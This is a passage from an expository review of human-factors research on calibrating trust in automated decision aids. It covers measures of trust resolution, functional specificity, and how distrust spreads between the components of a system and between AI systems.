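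Murphy's partition needs many more recommendations, because chance alone produces some apparent resolution. If a user's trust takes four values at random, with no connection to the bags, the expected resolution term is 3/*n* × 0.1875, where *n* is the number of recommendations. This is 0.014 for 40 recommendations, more than A's true value of 0.0125, and 0.0014 for 400. Using more groups also increases the apparent resolution. If a participant uses a 0–100 slider and never gives the same rating twice, every group contains one recommendation, and the resolution term equals the uncertainty term whatever the participant knows. Baranski and Petrusic avoided this by sorting confidence from 50% to 100% into six categories.

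| Measure | Levels of capability | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of groups | 2 | 1 per person, from many people |
| Slope | 2, or 3 to check that the line is straight | 1 per level at least, about 10 if ratings are noisy |
| Correlation | 3 | 1 per level at least, about 10 if ratings are noisy |
| Murphy's partition | no set number, but the aid must sometimes be right and sometimes wrong | hundreds, sorted into a few groups |
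| Gamma | 2, though 4 give six pairs | 1 per level at least |
| ROC area and *d′* | 2 conditions, or right and wrong recommendations | dozens in each condition |

The larger numbers are rules of thumb for measuring one person. They would be smaller for a group average.

The order of the levels also matters. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which an aid's reliability fell from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then 0%. If trust changes too little in such a sequence, participants may be unable to distinguish the levels, or may be slow to notice each change. An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by having other participants experience the levels in the opposite order.

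### Sensitivity and performance

*Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) examined whether people with better-calibrated trust also perform better. Participants screened bags for dangerous objects with an aid whose accuracy rose from 80% to 95% in five-point steps across successive blocks for some people and fell from 95% to 80% for others. The researchers scored calibration in several ways, including trust sensitivity, a measure of resolution defined as how much a person's trust changes as the aid's actual reliability changes. They found that calibration was only weakly related to task performance and to detection of the aid's failures.

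This is evidence against the assumption that better-resolved trust always leads to better results. But the aid's reliability varied by only 15 points, which left sensitive users little to gain. Someone whose trust stayed at 87.5% would never have been more than 7.5 points wrong. Their Brier score would be 0.003125 worse than a perfectly calibrated user's, a quarter of the gap between B and A. If the participants were right less than 80% of the time on their own, accepting the aid's advice may have been sensible in every block, so noticing the changes would rarely have changed what they should do.

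The narrow range also makes sensitivity harder to measure. Σ*c*² is 125 for these four levels and 500 for the luggage program, so with the same number of ratings, the slope's standard error is twice as large for these four levels. A researcher would need four times as many ratings to match the luggage program's precision. This measurement error tends to weaken any observed relationship between sensitivity and performance.

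Merritt and colleagues mention another reason why sensitivity might not help. People whose trust changes dramatically may overreact, as F does, and make poor decisions about when to rely on the aid. A simple correlation between sensitivity and performance might not show this, because performance might be best at moderate sensitivity.

### Five packages of predictions

Ventura and colleagues tested whether information given in advance helps people calibrate their trust. They preregistered the study and recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with a computer program's melanoma score, an estimate of the prediction's reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. After each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100.

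Participants received one of five introductions. One group saw no example predictions, another saw two confident ones, another two unconfident ones, and another one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slight blurring, rotation or changes in brightness could greatly alter the program's output. Separately, the researchers assigned each participant to one of five packages of cases, which differed in how good the program's predictions were.

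The introductions had little effect. The clearest difference was in average trust during the task, which was about 73 in the group that learned about the program's limitations and about 67 in the group that saw no examples. These averages don't measure resolution. An introduction that improved resolution would make trust rise more steeply from the worse packages to the better ones, and could do so without changing average trust.

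The packages are more relevant, and explained 6.4% of the variance in participants' trust during the task. They explained an average of 30.6% of the variance in the distance between trust and measures of the program's actual performance. Ventura and colleagues conclude from the larger figure that participants seem to have noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

The packages can explain much of the variance in distance even when participants' trust has no resolution at all. Suppose every participant gave a rating of 70, and the program was right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in the five packages. The distances between rating and accuracy would be 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 points. The packages would then explain all the variance in distance, although no participant had noticed any difference in accuracy.

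The 6.4% figure is better evidence because it concerns trust itself, and it suggests a small effect. Average trust varied between packages with a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with about 12 points among people in the same package. It still doesn't establish resolution, because explained variance has no direction, and trust might have been higher for some of the worse packages. To find out, one would plot each package's average trust against its proportion of correct predictions and calculate the slope.

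Such a slope would describe the groups, not individuals, because each participant saw only one package. Fifteen ratings are also too few to apply Murphy's partition to one person. If the program were right 70% of the time and a participant's ratings fell at random into three groups, the expected resolution term would be 0.028, more than twice A's value in the luggage example.

Participants' calibration did not improve as they worked through the cases, but they did not find out which of the program's predictions were right. They could judge its quality only from the images and the scores on the screen. The study is therefore a weak test of whether people can learn to distinguish good predictions from bad ones when they find out which were right.

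## Functional specificity: trust in a part or in the whole

The luggage program does one job, but many decision aids do several. A program in a control room might raise an alert when a machine behaves abnormally and then suggest a cause, and it may be much better at one of these tasks than the other. Functional specificity is the degree to which a user's trust attaches to each function separately. Lee and See define trust with high functional specificity as reflecting the capabilities of particular subfunctions and modes, and trust with low functional specificity as reflecting the capabilities of the entire system.

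### Levels of detail

In their discussion of how displays influence trust, Lee and See write that a person can focus trust on a group of automatic controllers, one controller, or one mode of that controller. In a car, the group might be all the driver-assistance features. One controller would be the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and one mode might be its setting for stop-and-go traffic.

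Research on trust between people uses a similar scale, from trust in human nature to trust in a specific person. Lee and See cite Couch and Jones, who in 1997 found no reliable relationship between general and specific trust. Trust can also depend on different things at different levels. In a 2000 study by Tan and Tan, employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on perceived support and justice. Lee and See suggest that users of automation may likewise need specific information at each level of detail before their trust becomes functionally specific.

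What counts as a part depends on the user as well as the engineering. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, point out that adaptive cruise control may run on many algorithms, yet a driver can regard it as a single component. Drivers learn to divide the system into parts through its interface and their experience of using it. A researcher who asks about parts that users don't distinguish will find little specificity in their trust, however much they know about the system.

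Lopez and colleagues use two terms from a 2009 paper by Keller and Rice. A user with component-specific trust judges each component on its own record, while one with system-wide trust judges several components as one unit. Lopez and colleagues count any influence of one component on trust in another as system-wide trust, whereas Lee and See treat specificity as a matter of degree. Suppose a user's trust in a faulty component falls by 30 points and her trust in a sound one falls by 2. Her trust is system-wide by Lopez and colleagues' rule but still highly specific in Lee and See's sense.

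### One strong function and one weak one

Suppose the control-room program is right 95% of the time about whether to raise an alert and 65% of the time about the cause. Operators need the two functions equally often, so the program is right 80% of the time overall. One operator's trust in each function is 80. Her trust fits the program as a whole, but it is 15 points too low for the alerts and 15 points too high for the diagnoses.

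How harmful this is depends on how good she is without the program. Assume she follows a function if she trusts it more than her own judgement, and otherwise works alone.

| Operator's own accuracy on both tasks | What she does if her trust in both functions is 80 | Her overall accuracy | Her accuracy if she follows only the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | follows both functions | 80% | 85% |
| 85% | rejects both functions | 85% | 90% |

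If her own judgement is right 75% of the time, she misuses the diagnosis function by relying on it when it is 10 points less accurate than she is. If she is right 85% of the time, she fails to rely on the alerts, which are 10 points more accurate than she is. Both mistakes come from the same level of trust, so raising or lowering her trust in both functions equally would at best replace one mistake with the other.

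An operator loses nothing by trusting both functions equally if her own accuracy is below 65%, where she should follow both, or above 95%, where she should follow neither. Between those limits, she should treat the functions differently. The loss from trusting them equally is greatest, at 7.5 percentage points, for an operator who is right about 80% of the time when working alone.

As with the luggage program, the overall figure changes with the mix of work. On a shift with four alert decisions per diagnosis, it is 89%, although neither function has improved.

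Trust that is specific enough at one level of detail can be too general at a finer one. Suppose the diagnosis function has a quick mode that is right 50% of the time and a thorough mode that is right 80% of the time, and operators use them equally often. An operator who lowers her trust in the function to 65% matches its overall accuracy, but that level of trust is too high for the quick mode and too low for the thorough one.

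### Separate ratings and the spread of distrust

The simplest way to measure functional specificity is to ask people how much they trust each function, then compare the difference between their ratings with the difference in capability. If a system's alerts and diagnoses differ in capability by 30 points, an operator's trust ratings of 95 for the alerts and 65 for the diagnoses reflect the full difference, while ratings of 80 for both reflect none of it.

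In an experiment by Lopez and colleagues, 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or by delegating the task to a voice assistant. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the automation to adjust the lighting, separately for each room. They did this first after 12 trials without errors, and again after 48 trials in which the automation was right only 60% of the time in the living room and always right elsewhere.

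A single question per component keeps such a study short. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automation failures in driving, notes that single questions have low precision and give no information about people's reasons. Longer questionnaires are more precise but soon become tiring. Twelve questions about each of four components, before and after a failure, would require 96 answers. Researchers would also have to reword a questionnaire about "the system" to fit each component. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that altering a validated questionnaire can easily undo its validation.

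Another approach is to make one component fail and measure how much trust changes in a component that still works. If the diagnoses fail, and trust in them falls by 30 points while trust in the alerts falls by 9, the ratio of the second loss to the first is 0.3. A ratio of 0 means none of the loss spread, and a ratio of 1 means trust in both fell equally. The experimenter also needs a control group in which nothing fails, because trust in the working component may change as people gain experience.

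The two approaches can give opposite results. Lopez and colleagues gave half of their participants one assistant for the whole house and the other half four assistants with different voices. With four assistants, average trust in the three error-free rooms went from 45 to 42 once the living-room errors began, which was not a statistically significant change. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as component-specific trust. With one assistant, trust in those rooms rose from 46 to 65, which they interpret as system-wide trust because the errors in one room coincided with changes in trust everywhere.

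But the participants with one assistant also distinguished the living room more sharply from the other rooms, by 44 points compared with 18 in the other group. If the ratings are read as percentages, 44 is close to the true 40-point difference in reliability. By Lee and See's definition, the group with one assistant had the more specific trust. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may simply have calibrated their trust better, but prefer their own interpretation because trust in the sound rooms changed while their reliability did not.

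### The multitrait-multimethod analysis

Lee and See's evidence that trust can be functionally specific includes Lee and Moray's 1994 study of operators running a simulated plant. An analysis from that study showed that operators' trust was specific to the particular automatic controller and independent of their self-confidence. Lee and See do not report the correlations behind this conclusion.

The technique is called multitrait-multimethod analysis. According to Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, a researcher measures each of several traits with each of several methods and arranges the correlations in a table. For the control-room program, the traits could be trust in the alerts and trust in the diagnoses, and the methods could be a trust rating and an estimate of how many of the next 20 outputs will be right. The invented correlations below show what the researcher would look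 for.

| Measures compared across operators | If trust is specific | If trust is general |
|---|---|---|
| Same function, rating and estimate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Different functions, both ratings | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Different functions, both estimates | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Different functions, rating and estimate | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The high correlation in the top row shows that the two methods measure the same thing. If trust is specific, the correlations between different functions should be clearly lower, even when the method is the same. Using two methods guards against a misleading result from either one. For example, some people give high ratings to everything, which makes trust in the two functions look more closely connected than it is. Noisy ratings make it look less connected, but they would also lower the correlation in the top row.

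The methods have to measure the same kind of trust, and even established questionnaires may not. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared a questionnaire by Jian and colleagues with one by Chancey and colleagues and found that they measure different things.

A high correlation between trust in different functions does not prove that trust lacks specificity. Suppose three operators rate their trust in a system's alerts at 95, 85 and 75, and their trust in its diagnoses at 65, 55 and 45. The correlation across operators is 1, yet each operator trusts the alerts 30 points more than the diagnoses. A low correlation does not prove specificity either, because people may distinguish functions in ways unrelated to capability. The correlation analysis therefore works best alongside a comparison of average trust in each function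 with how good that function is.

### What a global questionnaire misses

A questionnaire that asks only about the whole program cannot measure functional specificity. An operator who trusts the alerts at 95 and the diagnoses at 65 might reasonably rate the program at 80. An operator who trusts both at 80 might give the same rating, and so might one who mistakenly trusts the alerts at 65 and the diagnoses at 95. More questions about the whole program would measure overall trust more precisely but would not distinguish these operators.

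Repeating the questionnaire after a failure does not show whether trust fell in one function or in both. If overall trust falls from 80 to 70, trust in the diagnoses may have fallen by 20 points and trust in the alerts not at all, or both may have fallen by 10.

These examples assume that people average their trust in the functions when they answer, which they may not do. Lee and See report that trust tends to depend on an automated system's worst behaviour. An operator may therefore be thinking mainly about the diagnoses when she rates the program, and could give it a low overall rating even though she has a high opinion of the alerts.

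### Decisions about the whole system

Lee and See argue that high functional and temporal specificity make trust more likely to match what a particular element of the automation can do at a particular time. They recommend high specificity to designers. This is good advice when an operator can follow the alerts and ignore the diagnoses, but some decisions concern the whole system.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that system-wide trust may be preferable in a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works, because an operator should stop using all the subsystems once one becomes unreliable. However, this is an argument about reliance more than trust. An operator can trust three pumps and shut down the plant because she distrusts the fourth, and she will also know which pump to repair.

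Trust in the whole makes more sense for a swarm of robots that an operator directs as a group. Someone who cannot give the robots separate orders would have little use for detailed trust in each one. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* concludes that system-wide trust is relevant to such systems. It recommends that designers show the swarm's performance and health so that people don't abandon a swarm that still works or overtrust one that doesn't.

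The performance of the whole can also differ from the average of its parts. If a repair crew needs both a correct alert and a correct diagnosis, and errors in the two are independent, the control-room program provides both only about 62% of the time (0.95 × 0.65). Parts that work well individually can interact badly. Several accurate hospital monitors may together produce so many alarms that staff miss an important one, and nobody would predict this from each monitor's record.

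### When one part is evidence about another

An operator who judges each component only on its own record ignores what the components have in common. When two functions use the same sensor, share software or come from the same maker, a failure in one is some evidence about the other. For example, if the diagnosis function fails in a way that suggests bad sensor data, and the alerts use the same data, the operator has reason to doubt both.

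A small Bayesian example shows how much trust should spread from one function to another. An operator starts using a new program with an alert function and a diagnosis function. Each function is either good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right 50% of the time. The operator thinks the maker is equally likely to be careful or careless. Good functions make up 80% of a careful maker's functions and 20% of a careless maker's. Each function therefore starts with a 50% chance of being good and an expected accuracy of 70%.

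The first diagnosis is wrong. Good functions err 10% of the time and poor ones 50% of the time, so the chance that the diagnosis function is good falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/6, or about 17%.

The error is also evidence about the maker. A careful maker's function errs with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, and a careless maker's with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42. The chance that the maker is careful therefore falls from 50% to

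0.18 / (0.18 + 0.42) = 30%,

and the chance that the alert function is good falls to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%.

The expected accuracy of the diagnoses has now dropped from 70% to about 57%, and that of the alerts from 70% to about 65%, although the operator has not yet seen an alert. The drop for the alerts is 36% of the drop for the diagnoses. To match the evidence, her trust in the alerts should fall from 70 to about 65, but not as far as 57.

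The right ratio depends on how closely the functions are connected. It would be 1 if careful makers produced only good functions and careless makers only poor ones, and 0 if the maker had no effect on their quality. So an experimenter who finds that some distrust has spread between functions can't call this a mistake without knowing what the functions share, or what participants had reason to think they share.

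Pooling also helps when a function has a short record. Suppose that comparable functions are right 80% of the time on average, and that their accuracies vary around this with a standard deviation of about 12 points. If a new function has been right *x* times in *n* uses, a standard Bayesian estimate of its accuracy is

(*x* + 10 × 0.8) / (*n* + 10).

The 10 gives the operator's knowledge of comparable functions the same weight as ten uses of this one. It would be larger if the functions were more alike. If a function has been right once in three uses, its raw record is 33%, but the estimate is 69%. If it has been right 33 times in 100 uses, the estimate is 37%, because the function's own record now has most of the weight.

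This pooling is compatible with Lee and See's definition, which requires trust to reflect each function's capability but does not restrict the evidence a person may use. But it conflicts with strictly component-specific trust, in which nothing that happens to one component affects trust in another.

Pooling is a mistake when the components have nothing relevant in common, or when the operator knows the cause was local, such as a broken sensor that only the diagnosis function uses. It is also a mistake to give it too much weight once the other component has its own record. In the example with the two makers, four correct alerts in a row raise their expected accuracy to 85%, compared with 87% if the wrong diagnosis had never happened. After ten, both figures are about 90%. In the second part of Lopez and colleagues' experiment, participants delegated the lights in each sound room about 17 times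 on average with four assistants and about 24 times with one, and the automation was right every time. By then, the living-room errors gave them little reason to distrust the automation in the other rooms.

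## What happens to trust when one component fails

Experiments in which one part of a system fails have produced conflicting results about trust in the parts that still work. In simulated process plants, operators lost trust in the faulty controller but not in the others. When people monitored gauges using several decision aids, one unreliable aid made them rely less on the perfectly reliable ones. In *Trust in systems*, Atchley, Barr and colleagues (2024) list 17 unresolved questions about trust. They mention "contagion" as a subject researchers have studied and find many inconsistencies in the literature.

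### Faults in simulated plants

In Lee and Moray's 1992 and 1994 experiments, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lopez and colleagues describe the plant as having three subsystems, each of which the operator could run by hand or leave to an automatic controller. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action, while the other two worked perfectly. Operators rated their trust, and the experimenters recorded their use of automatic control. Lee and See report that a fault did not lower trust in other controllers that were similar but functionally independent.

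Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with a plant of this kind. In one, operators more often checked automation they distrusted than automation they trusted. This habit may help keep trust specific, because an operator who keeps checking the suspect controller soon learns whether it is causing the trouble.

Muir and Moray reported two similar experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the plant or to other systems. This is roughly what someone pooling evidence rationally would do if two functions of one component have more in common than two separate components do.

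Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced operators' trust in it, even when the incompetence did not affect the plant's overall performance. Operators still kept their trust in the sound components.

Failing to detect an effect on the other components is weaker evidence than measuring one would be. Suppose a fault lowered trust in the working controllers by an average of 8 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points across operators. An experiment would need about 50 operators to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant drop. A smaller experiment could easily miss a drop of this size.

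Lee and See add that the exact degree of functional specificity depends on the information operators receive and on their goals. Operators at the plant had a reason to judge each controller separately, since they had to choose between automatic and manual control for each subsystem.

### Gauges with one unreliable aid

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying an unmanned aircraft. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Keller and Rice concluded that participants combined their experience of both aids into one overall impression of reliability instead of evaluating each aid separately.

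Their companion journal article is *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). The aids in that work were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and participants could agree with an aid or ignore it, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). The evidence is therefore about behaviour, and trust is only inferred from it.

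If people formed a single impression by averaging across the aids, they would trust the perfect aids too little and the unreliable one too much. The table shows the trust levels this would produce for three sets of aids like those in the gauge experiments, with trust and reliability on the same percentage scale.

| Aids | Average reliability | Trust in each perfect aid | Trust in the unreliable aid |
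|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect, one 75% reliable | 87.5% | 12.5 points too low | 12.5 points too high |
| Three perfect, one 70% reliable | 92.5% | 7.5 points too low | 22.5 points too high |
| Seven perfect, one 70% reliable | 96.25% | 3.75 points too low | 26.25 points too high |

If users average their trust across all the gauges, then the more gauges there are, the less one bad aid lowers trust in the perfect ones and the more users overtrust the bad one. In a large system, misuse of the bad aid would then be a bigger worry than disuse of the good ones.

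Distrust could also spread without averaging. A user might trust the bad aid exactly as little as it deserves and still trust the others slightly less. Lopez and colleagues describe the usual finding as a "pull-down", in which people lose trust in the unreliable part and lose a smaller amount in the reliable ones. Researchers call both patterns system-wide trust, although only averaging leads to overtrust in the bad aid. An experimenter could tell the patterns apart by comparing how much people rely on the bad aid when the other aids are perfect with how much they rely on it when every aid is equally bad.

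In Keller and Rice's task, the unreliable aid made up half of the system. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges in a 2010 experiment, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one. They also dropped the second task, and their imperfect aid missed failures instead of raising false alarms. Participants still relied on the aids largely as a single system.

*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) reports a four-gauge experiment with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. The researchers measured how often participants agreed with the aids' recommendations. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but the agreement rates still suggested a largely system-wide strategy.

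Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid's errors were false alarms for some participants and misses for others. Tunstall and colleagues measured two behaviours that the psychologist Joachim Meyer had distinguished. Compliance is acting when an aid reports a problem. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, is taking no action while the aid indicates all is well.

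Both kinds of error reduced people's use of the perfect aids, and false alarms reduced it more than misses did on both measures. This suggests that a false alarm lowers people's general opinion of the aids, since it is a reason to doubt reports of problems but not silence, and so might have been expected to affect only compliance. False alarms may also be easier to notice. Someone who responds to one looks at the gauge and sees that nothing is wrong, while someone looking elsewhere can overlook a miss.

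People may agree less often with a perfect aid without trusting it less. A participant who learns that one of eight aids makes mistakes may decide to check every gauge because that is easier than remembering which one needs it, even if she knows which aid is at fault. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kluck and colleagues found the same pattern in trust ratings in 2018. Their participants identified targets with the help of four unmanned aircraft, and both their compliance and their trust ratings reflected the system as a whole rather than each aircraft.

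Lopez and colleagues cite a 2011 flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller in which system-wide trust worsened people's performance with every subsystem, reliable or not. They also report slower responses and more unnecessary checking of aids across this literature.

A reliable aid can also seem more trustworthy next to an unreliable one, a finding for which Lopez and colleagues cite Ross (2008), *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*. In Ross's study, participants worked with two teammates of different reliability on a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which unmanned ground vehicles searched an office building. They adjusted their trust and reliance to each teammate's actual reliability, but their view of one teammate also biased their view of the other. The size and direction of the bias depended on whether they believed the teammates were two humans, two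 similar robots or two dissimilar robots.

### Imagined failures

Rice and colleagues had 94 Americans read about a four-hour flight in an online survey. In one version, an alarm sounded and the oxygen masks fell, and the pilot then explained that the automation had failed and there was no emergency. The other version left out the failure. Everyone then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat video monitors, from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

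Another 120 people imagined driving a rental car whose low-fuel light came on although the tank was almost full. They rated the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes. In both surveys, people who had read about a failure gave lower ratings overall. The partial eta squared was 0.37 for the aircraft and 0.33 for the car. This measure is the share of variance associated with the failure after excluding variance due to other factors.

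These effect sizes describe the average rating of all five devices, including the broken one, so they don't measure how much the loss of trust spread to the other four. If the failure lowered trust in the masks by 3 points and left the other four ratings unchanged, the average would still fall by 0.6 points. The analysis would also find that the failure affected some devices more than others, as Rice and colleagues did (0.29 and 0.30). Evidence of spread has to come from the separate ratings of the devices that still worked. Rice and colleagues plot these and report a clear loss, but the large effect sizes are little help in judging how big it was.

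Gender, age, income and experience with automation did not predict how far the loss of trust spread. The only significant predictor was how negatively people feel when automated devices fail, which explained 21% of the variance in lost trust in the aircraft devices that still worked and 18% for the car.

However, nobody rated their trust before the failure. Rice and colleagues calculated each person's loss by subtracting that person's rating from the average rating in the group without a failure. Since the average was the same for everyone, a lower rating always meant a larger loss. Someone who has always distrusted machines would appear to have lost a lot of trust. The predictor may therefore identify people who generally have low trust in automation. If it predicted ratings equally well in the group that read about no failure, it would have nothing to do with how distrust spreads.

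Winter, Rice and colleagues (2016), in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*, also surveyed 782 people in the United States and India about aircraft and rental cars. In both settings, trust in the other devices was lower after one had failed. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, used the oxygen-mask scenario with 392 people in the same two countries. Participants rated their trust in the failed automation and four other devices, and then in the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. The failure affected trust in the people as well as the devices. American participants gave more extreme answers than Indian participants, and emotion accounted for part of the link between the failure and the ratings.

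Some of this spread may be sensible. A maintenance manager is responsible for the whole aircraft, so a faulty mask system is some evidence about the manager's work, and therefore about the landing gear. It is less clear why the fault would be evidence about the flight attendants.

Answers about imagined failures are weaker evidence than the laboratory experiments, partly because survey participants had no record of the other devices to weigh against the failure. An operator in the gauge task sees a perfect aid succeed many times, while a survey participant knows only that something on the aircraft broke. One failure should count most when people have no information about the other devices, yet Rice and colleagues consider it striking that distrust spread under this condition.

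Participants may also have assumed that the failure was supposed to affect their ratings, because they rated the devices immediately after reading about it. The group without a failure read a calmer story, with no alarm or falling masks, so the difference between the groups could partly reflect fear. This fits the role of emotion in Mehta and Rice's results. A better comparison would be a flight on which something equally alarming happens for a reason unrelated to automation, such as sudden turbulence.

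Both stories are also about false alarms, whose effect on trust spread to other components more than that of misses in Tunstall and colleagues' experiment. A story about a low-fuel light that failed to come on might have had less effect. Finally, the ratings had no consequences, since participants didn't have to act on any distrust of the imaginary autopilot. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that people may say one thing and do another, and that trained pilots might respond differently from passengers.

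### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues' smart-home experiment is closer to everyday use than the gauge tasks, and its participants chose when to use the automation. Trust in the three error-free rooms rose from 46 to 65 when one voice assistant ran the whole house, and hardly changed when each room had its own assistant. The effect size (partial eta squared) for this difference in pattern was 0.17.

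With four assistants, trust in the sound rooms changed about 0.15 times as much as trust in the living room, a small spillover that was not statistically significant. With one assistant, the ratio was about −0.7, because trust in the sound rooms rose while trust in the living room fell. Neither group showed the substantial drop in trust in the sound rooms that the gauge experiments suggested.

Lopez and colleagues also recorded how often participants delegated the lights in each room.

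| Share of trials in which participants delegated the lights | Before the errors | After the errors began |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant: living room | 35% | 28% |
| One assistant: other rooms, average | 34% | 51% |
| Four assistants: living room | 35% | 22% |
| Four assistants: other rooms, average | 36% | 35% |

After the errors began, participants generally used the living-room automation less and the other automation more, and the number of assistants did not significantly affect this change. Judging by the averages, however, the whole increase in use in the other rooms came from the group with one assistant, as did the increase in trust. With 41 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference in behaviour between the groups.

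The larger problem is that the study had no control group in which nothing failed. Average trust was only about 45 after the error-free trials, and more practice might have raised trust in the rooms where the automation worked, even without errors elsewhere. If that trust would have risen to 65 anyway, distrust did not spread at all in the group with one assistant, but it spread a great deal in the group with four, where something held trust down at 42. This would be the opposite of what Lopez and colleagues concluded. They suggest another study in which reliability stays constant.

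### Why the results differ

The plant and gauge experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Experiments that changed one condition at a time are more informative.

People with a heavy workload may not have the attention to track each aid separately. Lopez and colleagues point out that the studies with system-wide results often imposed time limits, a difficult main task or a second task. They suggest that people under such pressure may see complete reliance on the automation as their only option, which leaves them little freedom to treat its parts differently. Participants in their study worked at their own pace and had an average self-confidence above 90 out of 100.

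But Rice and Geels removed the second task and still found system-wide reliance. Survey respondents had no workload, and their distrust spread too. A heavy workload may increase the spread, but is not necessary for it.

Operators can hardly trust each component on its merits without learning how it performs. In Geels and colleagues' experiment, though, feedback improved performance but did not lead participants to trust each component separately. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw gave participants feedback on every component in a 2016 experiment with unmanned aircraft. Lopez and colleagues report that this feedback stopped participants from trusting all the components equally, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

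Feedback therefore seems to reduce the spread without eliminating it. Under Lopez and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule, Walliser's result falls in the same class as Keller and Rice's, but the feedback made trust more specific in Lee and See's sense.

Trust might spread between aids on neighbouring gauges because identical aids are hard to tell apart. Kluck and colleagues tested this by giving half of their participants four aircraft that looked alike and the other half four that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Trust was system-wide in both groups. In the plant experiments, distrust did not spread between controllers that Lee and See describe as similar. But in the oxygen-mask surveys, it spread from a mask system to a chief executive, though the two have no obvious similarity.

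Physical resemblance is therefore a poor predictor of how distrust spreads. People's beliefs about what the parts have in common may predict it better. This would explain why distrust spread between two functions of one component in Muir and Moray's experiments, and why it might spread across everything that belongs to one airline. *System-Wide Trust* (2022) explored this possibility by asking people to rate six crew members and six automated components on similarity, functional relatedness and trust. The paper was motivated by the observation that few if any earlier studies had examined where users think a system begins and ends.

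According to Lopez and colleagues, only three studies in this literature took place over several days: two by Lee and Moray, and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in 2000. All three are among the few that found component-specific trust. Most other experiments gave people about an hour or less with the system.

This explanation agrees with rational pooling, in which a part's own record gradually outweighs evidence from the others. It also fits the surveys, where participants had no experience and distrust spread widely. A person in the gauge task may be somewhere in between. The explanation is incomplete, however, because people in Lopez and colleagues' own experiment showed little pull-down despite using the smart home for under an hour. They had little at stake and plenty of time, so low workload may have partly substituted for long experience.

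When Lopez and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested the effect of length of experience on its own. Researchers could test it directly by repeating the gauge task over several days, with some participants under time pressure and others not, and collecting separate trust ratings at the end of each day. If distrust of the perfect aids faded with practice in both groups, the plant and gauge results would mostly describe different stages of the same process. If it persisted, the explanation would more likely lie in the tasks. A plant operator decides how to run each subsystem and can take over any of them, while a person at the gauges receives a series of recommendations in much the same form.

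Long experience and clear separation between the parts currently seem the most plausible reasons for the plant results, though the evidence for both is indirect. There is better evidence that neither workload nor appearance fully explains the results.

### From one AI system to another

Distrust can also spread between systems that different organisations run. Longoni, Cian and Kyung reported in 2023 that people generalise from the failures of AI systems in government more readily than from those of human officials. People were more inclined to expect mistakes from a second algorithm after learning that the first had made one than from a second person after learning of the first person's mistake. The researchers call this algorithmic transference and attribute it to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

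Drawing a wider conclusion from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's is different from disliking algorithms in general. Someone could think equally well of an algorithm and an official before any failure, and judge both equally harshly afterwards, yet still generalise more from the algorithm's mistake. Ross's experiment shows why harshness and generalisation need separate measures. Her participants were less likely to agree with a human teammate after an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same error. So people may penalise an individual human more for a mistake but spread the blame for a machine's mistake more widely.

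In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli and colleagues had participants read about a chatbot or human assistant that behaved immorally. This worsened their opinion of both the assistant and the group it belonged to, chatbots or human assistants. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the assistant a name and described it only as an AI or a human. The bad behaviour still affected opinions of AI systems in general, but not opinions of humans in general. The name may have been enough to make the human, but not the AI, seem like an individual.

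These were judgements of moral character, and a person may think an AI system capable of wrongdoing without doubting its ability to read an X-ray. The results are closer to the purpose basis of trust than to the performance basis. As in the oxygen-mask surveys, participants read about the systems and did not use them.

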